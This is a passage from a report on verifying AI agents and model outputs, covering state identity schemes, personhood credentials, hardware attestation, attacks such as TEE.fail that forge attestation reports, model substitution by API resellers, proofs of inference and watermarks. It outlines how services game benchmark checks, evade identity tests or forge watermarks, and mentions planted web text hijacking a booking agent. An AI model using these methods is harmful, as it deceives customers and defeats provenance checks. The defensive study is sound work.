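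China has a national identity service for the internet. Under rules in effect since July 2025, a person can obtain a number and a certificate from the state and show them to online platforms instead of giving a name and identity card number. Only natural persons with a valid identity document can apply, so an AI agent could only use its owner's number and certificate.

### NIST as a standard-setter

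Governments also influence agent identity by recommending technical standards. NIST's agent identity project is part of its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which shows companies how to apply existing standards. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, which metadata an agent's identity needs and how agents differ from ordinary software services. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

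The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the standards under consideration, including OAuth, SPIFFE, the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools, and a standard for creating and closing accounts across systems. All can work without a state-issued identity. The project also covers tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that an organization can judge how risky an action is.

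Hogan Lovells adds that later versions may cover external agents from untrusted sources, which the project excludes for now. Starting inside one organization makes sense because an employer can require every agent on its network to register and can dismiss anyone who ignores the rule, while the airline has no such power over a stranger's agent.

NIST's project has moved slowly compared with the field. The agency still invites comments on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and now reviews them on a rolling basis. It has released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but hasn't decided whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the February draft used "AI", but it describes the same kind of agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et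 al., 2026), published in October as the second post in a NIST series, offers principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. NIST can't compel the startup or the airline to follow its guidelines, but they matter because federal agencies use them and suppliers tend to follow.

### Proof of being one person

To enforce a limit of two cheap seats per customer, an airline only needs to know that each customer is a different human being, not what their names are. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential for this purpose. The issuer gives each person at most one, and services can't use it to learn who the person is or to connect their activity on different sites, even if the services cooperate with the issuer. A government is an obvious candidate to issue these credentials, since it already tries to list each person exactly once.

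One way to build it starts with a secret *k* on the holder's device. The issuer adds the matching public key to a list of valid holders. When the traveller visits a service, her device computes a pseudonym:

*p* = F(*k*, name of the service)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can work out *k* from *p*. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that *p* comes from a secret belonging to someone on the list, without showing which entry is hers. The airline always sees the same *p* for the same person, so it will notice if she comes back for a third seat. A hotel sees a different *p* and can't match it to the airline's.

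Now suppose she lets her agent use the credential. The proof still verifies with no human present, so the airline can't use it to keep software out. But the two-seat limit holds, because ten thousand copies of the agent using her secret would all produce the same *p* and could buy only two seats between them. Adler and colleagues include this kind of delegation among the uses of their proposal, since an agent could show that it acts for a real person without naming her. Such a credential would also have hindered the operator on Base who used 80 wallets to praise ten agents, because the operator would have needed 80 people.

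Those people may be willing to rent out their credentials. If a ticket reseller makes $20 on each cheap seat, or $40 per credential, he can pay strangers $10 to use theirs and still profit. The airline can ban a pseudonym it catches, and the lender then loses her own access to that airline's sales, which would worry a frequent flyer but not somebody who never flies. The privacy protection makes the trade harder to detect, because the issuer can't see that one reseller is using five hundred credentials. Personhood credentials therefore suit votes, reviews and rationed goods, where one cheat gains little. To guard against unpaid fares, the airline needs the customer's name or payment in advance.

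### What a court can do with a name

The best argument for state identity is that it links an agent to a person or company with legal duties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The case was simple partly because the chatbot was on the airline's own website, so nobody disputed whose it was. In a dispute over a customer's agent, a tribunal would first have to establish whose agent it was, and a signed grant of authority from an identified person would show this.

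The name on an agent's certificate doesn't settle who pays when the agent overspends. If an agent authorized to spend $400 buys a $930 ticket, the traveller will point to the limit, the airline may blame the startup behind the agent, and the startup may blame the company that trained the model. Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions, and they can consider evidence outside the certificate, such as the traveller's emails. They can also hold certificate issuers liable. If a qualified trust service provider, such as a company that certifies signatures, causes damage by breaching its duties, EU law presumes it was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

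States can also reach far more people than most alternatives. Italians can activate their wallet through SPID, a login system with 41.5 million registered users, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*. That is hundreds of times the size of the PGP web of trust's strong set in 2013. Most SPID users may not have installed the wallet, but their identities have already been checked, which is the hard part.

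The law is a weak deterrent when the sums are small. Suing someone in another country over a $390 fare would usually cost more than the fare, so the airline may care more about a confirmed payment than about a name. Legal identity is more useful when an agent can sign a large contract or cause damage on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Missing people and undeclared agents

Germany's wallet requires an identity card or a residence permit, so a tourist or an undocumented migrant can't have one. Such people can still use the older methods while the wallet remains voluntary and airlines keep those methods open. (The section on governments and dominant companies discusses exclusion as a punishment.)

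Foreign agents are a larger gap for an airline that sells worldwide. The Commission's lists cover providers that member states have registered. Norway and Switzerland are testing their own wallets and Ukraine is adapting its state app to the EU's standards, but Britain has no plans to join. If the traveller lives in Brazil and the startup is in Singapore, neither will be on a European list. The airline could accept their governments' credentials, but it would first have to judge how well each country verifies its citizens' identities and whether its courts would help the airline.

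An agent that doesn't declare itself escapes all of these systems. It can open an ordinary browser, log in with the traveller's password and book a seat, and the airline will take it for a human customer. A register helps to find the owners of registered agents, but criminals won't register theirs. The airline can't refuse every order that lacks an agent's credential, because people who book by hand don't have one. To tell the two apart, it would have to ask customers to prove that they are human, and a customer could do so and then hand the browser back to her agent.

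## Hardware attestation

A certificate can identify the startup and a government credential can identify the traveller, but neither shows which program placed the order. The processor that ran the program can provide that evidence. Many server processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can sign a report of the software loaded into it. In remote attestation, a remote party checks this report before trusting the machine.

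The main TEEs for cloud servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on shared hardware. Normally the cloud company's hypervisor, the program that runs these virtual machines, can read everything inside them. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never receives. Intel's older SGX does something similar for a single program.

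### How a processor signs a report

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version. Suppose the startup runs its booking agent in a protected virtual machine on an AMD server, and the airline wants to know what is running there. The airline sends a fresh nonce so that nobody can answer with an old report.

The chip already has a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded. A small security processor on the chip computed it while the virtual machine was starting. For each block of memory it loaded, it updated a running hash:

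new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the block, its address, its type, its permissions)

The final value depends on every step, so even loading two blocks in a different order gives a different measurement.

The agent's software now requests a report from the security processor and supplies up to 64 bytes of data to include in it. This data should cover the airline's nonce and the public key that secures the connection, usually hashed together. If the key were left out, an attacker could get a genuine report from a protected machine and pass it on while a different machine handled the conversation. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's security settings, then signs the report.

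The chip derives its signing key from the firmware version and secrets that AMD fused into the chip at the factory. AMD certifies this key with a key for the processor family, and certifies the family key with its root key. Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, a chip with old, flawed firmware shouldn't be able to compute the key for newer firmware and appear updated.

The airline checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates up to AMD's root. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off, since a debugger could look inside the virtual machine. Finally, it compares the measurement with the value it expects for the startup's software.

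### Adding the GPU

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report from the main processor covers only part of the work. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have their own TEE mode, and *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how to check it.

Software in the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU signs a report with a key it created at startup, which a permanent key inside the device certifies. The software traces the certificate chain back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct firmware measurements and compares them with those in the report.

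The airline therefore needs two reports, one from Intel or AMD hardware about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA hardware about the GPU. It needs the first to rely on the second, because the measured software in the virtual machine checks the GPU and sets up the encrypted link to it. A GPU report alone doesn't show which computer is using the GPU.

Schambach and colleagues also point out that encryption protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor but not from administrators of Kubernetes, a program many companies use to manage their servers. These administrators can open a command session inside the virtual machine and read its data. ENCLAVEX releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, so an administrator who gets into the virtual machine still can't read the application's secrets.

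### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how this protection affects performance. It compares the same models with the protection on and off, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor.

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
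| Answering requests on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Answering requests with standard, unadjusted software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown on a protected GPU comes from sending it commands rather than from calculation. Each command from the main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer than it would without protection. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands to produce the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a batch of eight requests, which predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands together removes most of this delay.

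The other performance loss comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and better software can't remove it entirely. The loss is largest when answers are short. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and assumed the system was secure. They didn't measure the time needed to start the virtual machine or check the reports. Schambach and colleagues found much larger losses on an older H200 GPU, where protection cut throughput by 35% to 63%. They tested a small model with different software, so configuration probably explains some of the difference. A company that wants to protect its model can expect to spend some engineering time to get the loss down to 3%.

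### What a report proves

If the checks succeed, the airline knows that a genuine chip of a specific kind loaded specific software with specific settings. The Agent Name Service offers less, since its log records only which version an operator declared.

The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's core and the files needed to start it. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or a network. A language model may fill hundreds of gigabytes and usually arrives this way, so the measured software has to hash the model itself and include that hash in the data it gives the chip. (The next section considers attestation as a remedy for companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model.)

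The attestation report doesn't show that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues note that a chip will measure a program with a back door and sign the result. The report also doesn't show that the model behaves well. If text planted on a web page hijacks the booking agent halfway through a purchase, the measurement stays the same, because the attack changed only the data the agent was processing.

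The report also leaves out who asked for the ticket. For that, the airline still needs something like the traveller's signed grant. (The section on giving keys to AI agents discusses agents that hold a signing key inside a TEE.)

### Software that outsiders can rebuild

A measurement is a 384-bit number that is useful only once someone has linked it to a specific program. If the startup supplies the expected value, the airline learns only that the startup is running the program it measured, which could be one that overcharges customers.

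Outsiders need the source code and a reproducible build, which is a build process that turns the same code into exactly the same bytes every time. An auditor can then read the code, build it and calculate the measurement it should produce. Ordinary builds often insert the date or a folder name, and one such difference changes the measurement. The startup also has to publish again after each update, because every version has a new measurement.

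The cloud company's own software can also limit what outsiders can verify. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the firmware for its protected machines as a compiled program without the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of a layer that runs beneath its customers' systems, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy was built from it. Someone checking the startup's agent on either cloud has to trust the cloud company for part of what the chip measured.

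### Attesting a property

The startup may not want to publish its code, and the company behind the model almost certainly won't publish the weights. Property attestation lets them prove a fact about something they keep secret. The relying party asks an authority it trusts which measurements have the property, then checks the reported measurement against that list instead of against a single expected value.

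*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies hardware attestation to language models. Suppose the model company wants to show that its model scored 92% on a public test of reading fare rules. A measured program inside a TEE loads the secret model, runs the test, and puts the score in a report with hashes of the model, the test and the program. The airline can check the score without seeing the model. The same method can show that a company trained a model on a particular dataset.

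Training data often doesn't fit in protected memory, and the program reads it from disk in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same value in any order, and updates it as the program reads each record. A prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

The airline no longer needs access to the model, but it has to trust the program that took the measurements and whoever decides which values are acceptable. The property also has to be worth proving, since a model that interprets fare rules perfectly may still choose a flight with a fourteen-hour layover.

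*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes something similar for private software in general, with a builder and an auditor that run inside TEEs. It recommends that a neutral third party host them, because a developer who hosted the auditor might forge its certificates, and a dishonest host might steal the developer's code. Attacks disclosed since 2025 have shown that the choice of host matters a great deal, although in theory a TEE makes it irrelevant.

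### WireTap, TEE.fail and the Milan finding

An attestation report can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret. In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that obtained an attestation key for Intel SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Anyone who has such a key can sign false reports that pass every check.

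A month later, much of the same team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*) obtained an Intel key from a fully updated machine and could then forge reports for TDX as well. They also extracted a program's signing keys from inside AMD's newest SEV-SNP. In May 2026, Shen and Qin disclosed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted the root secret from which AMD's Milan chips derive their signing keys, and could therefore forge reports for any firmware version.

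| | WireTap | TEE.fail | Milan finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server | Full software control of the server |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | None beyond the server |
| Products affected | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5 with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA attestation indirectly | AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP |
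| Manufacturer's reply | Outside the threat model | Intel: outside the threat model; AMD: no mitigations planned | No action necessary |

An attacker may not need to spend even $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM, another physical attack from the same period, needs equipment costing less than $50.

For AI, the most worrying result involves NVIDIA's GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They forged the report from the Intel processor and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, so they didn't need to break the GPU.

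Intel repeats in its notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Asad and colleagues consider this reasonable because SEV-SNP was always meant to protect a customer from the cloud company's software, on the assumption that the company would not tamper with the machine. The distinction is a little strange, since the same company usually controls both the software and the machine, but physical tampering in a guarded data centre would take several people and might leave traces.

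That defence doesn't work for the Milan finding, because the attack requires only control of the server's software, and SEV-SNP is meant to resist an attacker with that control. Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions to prevent attackers from using an old flaw to impersonate updated firmware, and that protection fails on these chips. The airline could refuse reports from Milan chips, which it can recognize because AMD certifies each processor family under its own key, but it would also be refusing every honest customer who uses one.

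### When the owner is the attacker

Cloud data centers have guards who restrict physical access to the machines. Several blockchain networks had no such protection, because they let anyone join whose machine produced a valid attestation report. Their designers hoped the hardware would make it unnecessary to trust the machines' owners, but an owner has plenty of time to take a machine apart at home.

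All the computers that maintain Secret Network, which runs programs on encrypted data, share a master key that they keep inside SGX, so one dishonest owner could gain the key for the whole network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers joined a test version of the network with a forged report and received the secret seed used to derive its keys. They advised networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes".

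The post also explains why adding more machines helps with some problems and makes others worse. Suppose each of *n* owners independently has a probability *p* of being dishonest. If all the machines perform the same calculation and one honest machine is enough to expose a wrong answer, cheating succeeds only when every owner is dishonest, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If all the machines hold the same secret, one dishonest owner can reveal it, so the probability of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with certificate authorities. With *p* at 2%, three owners would all be dishonest only once in 125,000 cases, but a secret shared by fifty machines would have about a 64% chance of leaking.

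So openness can suit a network that checks public results, provided the owners are independent, but it is a poor fit for one that handles travellers' private requests. A network can split a secret so that no single machine holds all of it, but according to the post, this makes everything slower.

The post found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network now automatically admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, while other machines need a place on an approved list or approval by vote. Flashbots, a company whose BuilderNet system assembles blocks for Ethereum, replied that the TEE.fail researchers had tested a laboratory copy and that its production system restricts who can operate it to avoid such attacks.

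This also affects ERC-8004's planned validation registry, which is meant to accept hardware reports. Many blockchain projects verify such reports with Automata's software, which accepted one of TEE.fail's forgeries on a test network. If the registry requires only a valid report, an agent's owner could forge one.

The traveller's laptop is a hard case for the same reason. The airline would be relying on a machine owned by the customer it wants to check.

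### Proof of custody

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that an ordinary report shows what code is running but not where. They propose adding evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a server started. The cloud company certifies its TPMs, and the relying party compares values found in both the TPM's record and the TEE's report to confirm that both describe the same machine. Several members of the team work at Flashbots, which uses TEEs in its products.

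The cloud company therefore becomes a second root of trust. Rezabek and colleagues argue that it can serve as one because the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would outweigh any gain. That seems right when an airline ticket is at stake, but it is less certain when a secret is worth billions or a government orders the attack.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no TPM. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in the manufacturer's certificates or in the report itself. An organization signs a certificate for the number of each machine it keeps, and the airline checks that the number matches the one in the report. An attacker who extracts a key from a processor at home can forge a report, but the report will contain the number of the attacker's own processor, which the organization has not certified. The extra check took about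 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organization can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, for example when it sells a server.

Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD issues special signing keys to cloud companies registered with it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its member organizations add machines by majority vote and may inspect a machine in person first, much as PGP users check passports.

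An organization's signature is only as reliable as its physical security and its staff. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers never reach the certified machines, and the Ritual author estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. A certificate can't show whether a technician later opened the server. It also doesn't protect against tampering with the processor before the organization bought it, although Intel's processors let the new owner reset some of the information involved.

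These schemes can let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines on the same terms as Google or Amazon, which would make an open network less dependent on a few cloud providers. But someone still has to decide whose buildings are secure. An airline might readily accept a certificate from a large German hosting company but not know whether to trust one from a server in a student's basement.

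### Dependence on the chip makers

Proof of custody adds a party to trust without removing the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys in their chips and can revoke them. NVIDIA also publishes the firmware values that a good GPU should report. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". Arm has designed a server TEE as well, but Sakurai had to test it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. (The section on governments and dominant companies considers what a state could do with a manufacturer's help.)

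Better chips could make custody less important. Chuang and colleagues explain that current server processors encrypt memory more weakly than Intel's older consumer chips did, because the designers wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has told them that a software update can't change this on existing processors, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026. The Trustless TEE Initiative hopes to develop open designs that people can inspect. These include a signing chip, which is a four-year programme by itself, whose key comes from tiny variations in the silicon and is hard to extract without destroying it.

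The airline can do less about a chip maker than browser makers can do about a certificate authority. Browser makers could block eMudhra's weak keys, and websites could get new certificates from a competitor. A flaw in a processor's memory encryption lasts as long as the processor, so to avoid it a startup has to move its agent to another machine, which may well have a chip from the same company.

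## Proving which model wrote an output

The travel startup doesn't run its own language model. It sends each request to another company's service, names the model it wants, and gets text back. If the provider secretly uses a smaller model, it saves money on every request, and the startup may not be able to tell from the text. The provider can also save money by using a quantized copy of the right model, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so needs less memory.

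### A test of 24 reseller endpoints

The risk is greater if the startup buys access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed a test of model identity. Three more (12.5%) matched the advertised model but deviated markedly from the official version.

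The LLMmap test sends an endpoint a set of carefully chosen questions and measures how far its answers are from those of each model in a reference database. The endpoint fails if the closest model isn't the advertised one. It counts as deviating markedly if the advertised model is closest, but at more than 1.25 times the distance measured for the official service.

The researchers measured LLMmap's error rates on three honest and three dishonest endpoints they built. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance doesn't explain eleven failures.

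The 45.83% failure rate is not a rate of fraud. In seven of the eleven failures, the closest match came from the same family as the advertised model. In two of those, it was the full-size version of an advertised "mini" model (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, for example), which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply. LLMmap also has to pick a model from its database even if the true one isn't there. It matched two resellers' "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. A model that small would probably have done much worse, so these endpoints may have been running a model that isn't in LLMmap's database.

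A fingerprint match can also be misleading. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced how much it could reason before answering. They consider a fingerprint match to be evidence of a model's identity, but not proof.

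### What the text gives away

Model Equality Testing, a statistical test, asks only whether a service's answers come from the same distribution as the real model's. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. A similarity function compares two answers, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The tester then computes:

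difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the real model's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large to be chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. On the six test endpoints in the reseller study, this method missed 18.67% of the substitutions, more than three times as many as LLMmap did.

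*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods then available, mostly on open models such as Llama 3, and considered how a dishonest service might evade them.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Only the service | Models often name their family but not their size; a hidden instruction can make them give another name |
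| Training a classifier on the text | Samples from each candidate model | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, at telling a quantized model from the original |
| Running a benchmark | Known scores for the real model | Quantized models score almost the same; a service can recognize the questions and use the real model for them |
| Model Equality Testing | Samples from the real model | If a quantized copy writes 20% of the answers, the test detects it no more often than chance |
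| Comparing token probabilities | A copy of the real model, and a service that reveals its probabilities | The most sensitive software method, but results also vary with hardware and software |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | A provider with suitable chips that agrees to use them | The strongest evidence; under 3% less throughput with 64 simultaneous requests |

Even the simplest check, comparing outputs for an exact match, doesn't work. When Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most likely token, the output of commercial services never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies of the models.

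The comparison dates from early 2025, and two of its judgments need updating. It rated TEEs the most robust defence before WireTap and TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access can forge TEE reports. It also described cryptographic proofs as too computationally demanding for large models, but researchers have since produced them for a model with 400 billion parameters.

### A receipt from the model company

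The model company can also sign its answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to do this that leaves the rest of the response unchanged. The startup sends a nonce with its request. The company hashes the request and the complete response, signs the two hashes together with the nonce, and attaches the signature to the response. The startup recomputes both hashes and verifies the signature.

Many services send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing. For these, AEX keeps a running hash:

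new hash = H(old hash, hash of the next piece)

The company signs the final value, so the startup can detect a missing or altered piece. An intermediary with a legitimate reason to rewrite something, such as a filter that removes personal data, signs a receipt for its change.

A receipt like this would make it hard for resellers to secretly substitute another model. If the startup orders GPT-5 and the reseller asks OpenAI for a cheaper model, OpenAI's signature will cover a different request from the one the startup sent. If the reseller uses another company's model, it can't produce OpenAI's signature. But this works only if OpenAI offers receipts and the startup insists on them.

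The receipt is weak evidence if the suspect is the model company itself. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Guan accepts this limit and says AEX doesn't prove which weights the company used, whether it added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true. A false receipt might still help the startup in court, since the company would have signed it. So far Guan has tested AEX only with a simulated model on one machine, where checking a receipt took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

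### Weights inside a TEE

With hardware attestation, the customer no longer has to trust the company's claim about which model it ran. The measured software that hashes the model's weights can also sign each answer with a key that never leaves the TEE. The customer can then verify that the answer came from a machine that had loaded weights with that hash.

The startup can compute the hash itself if the model is published, but if the model is secret, it needs someone to say which model the hash belongs to. An outside auditor could test the model and publish the hash with the results, and the startup would then know it was getting the model the auditor tested. Without an auditor, the startup can at least notice when the hash changes.

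The evidence is only as reliable as the security of the chip's signing key and of the building where the chip is kept. Song adds that the method ties companies to particular hardware and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some of them use to run their models.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model wrote an output without relying on the chip maker. The model company first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as the root hash of a Merkle tree. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt.

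Such proofs are practical because checking a large calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose the company says that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about *n*³ steps. The startup can instead pick a list of random numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² steps, or roughly 1,700 times fewer when *n* = 5,000. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost never agree. Proof systems extend this idea with a method called sumcheck, so that the startup doesn't need the matrices. They use lookup tables to check the steps that aren't multiplications.

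Producing the proof takes the most computation, and two systems published in November 2026 show how much is currently needed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one of them, FlashProve, as a defence against routing services that substitute models and attackers who tamper with answers. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents the other and compares the two.

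| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Longest text in one proof | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
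| What the proof covers | Every token, including random choices | By default one token, the most likely next one |

The FlashProve cost range comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because their baselines use different software and hardware. Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model anyone has proved so far. zkLLM, a system from 2024, could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters.

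Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token request, and each proof costs about 6.4 cents. If the travel agent makes twenty such requests to book a flight, the proofs add $1.28. That extra cost might be acceptable for a $390 ticket but not for casual chat.

Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary slightly between machines. The company has to serve customers this version. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge test, down from the original's 83.2%. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, enough to reconstruct them after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

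Song, an independent researcher, proposes a system for proving which model a company served, in which the company commits to the whole calculation and then proves only randomly chosen parts. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. With σ at one half and *k* at 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a company that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have almost no chance of passing. But the guarantee applies only when the bad fraction is at least σ, so with the default settings a company could skip almost half of the work in every answer and still pass. Lowering σ to one tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that real cheating is usually cruder, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. His most complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

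*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that requires even less computation. The company commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. A full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. The faster method provides less certainty because it can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

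None of these proofs shows which named model the weights belong to. If the model is secret, the startup still has to trust the company's claim that a given commitment is to its best model.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key marks part of the model's vocabulary as favoured, and the model uses those tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Suppose the key favours 30% of the vocabulary and a paragraph has 200 tokens. Text without the watermark would contain about 60 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. A paragraph with 90 is 4.6 standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

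Watermarking works only if the model's operator applies the watermark and the text is long enough for it to be detected. An answer like "Yes, $390" is too short. A positive result suggests that someone generated the text with a particular key, but a company can use one key for all its models, so the result may not show which model wrote it.

Usually only someone with the secret key can check for a watermark. AgentDID uses what Xu and colleagues call a publicly detectable watermark, which a credential issuer can check using public information instead of the model company's secret key.

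*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes SUMMARK, a method that watermarks the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The watermark gives each model its own list of favoured tokens. An auditor with advance access to each model chooses the lists and trains a small add-on that favours the right tokens. To check the watermark later, the auditor needs only the summary, the key and the name of the advertised model.

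At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected on average 97.5% of swapped summaries on general questions and more than 99.9% on mathematics and programming. Google's SynthID watermark, which wasn't designed to tell models apart, never detected more than 10% in the same test on mathematics. SUMMARK also detected most quantized models, but it detected an 8-bit copy of the smallest model only 3.6% of the time on programming questions. The main experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models.

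SUMMARK checks for a deliberately added signal instead of guessing from style, as the tests from 2025 did. But the provider has to install the add-on, and the test covers only the summary, so a dishonest provider could have the advertised model write the summaries and a cheaper one write the answers. Attackers can also forge the signal. When they trained a substitute model on watermarked summaries, the auditor accepted 62.9% of its forgeries in the worst case.

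### One paragraph, copied, edited and translated

Suppose a model writes the traveller a 200-token paragraph about her ticket, including the sentence "You can change this flight free of charge until 24 hours before departure." Somebody might want to establish that a certain company signed the paragraph, that a certain model generated it, or that the flight can be changed until then. Proving one of these claims doesn't prove the others, though people often confuse them. A company can sign text that an employee wrote, and a model on somebody's laptop can generate text that no company signed. If the real deadline is 48 hours before departure, even a perfect proof of inference shows only that the model generated the incorrect sentence. The traveller needs the airline's fare rules to check the deadline.

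A travel blogger now copies the paragraph into a post, a reader rewrites half of it, and another reader translates it into Portuguese.

| Evidence | Exact copy | Half the words replaced | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or statistical test of the service | Tests the service, not this paragraph | Same | Same |
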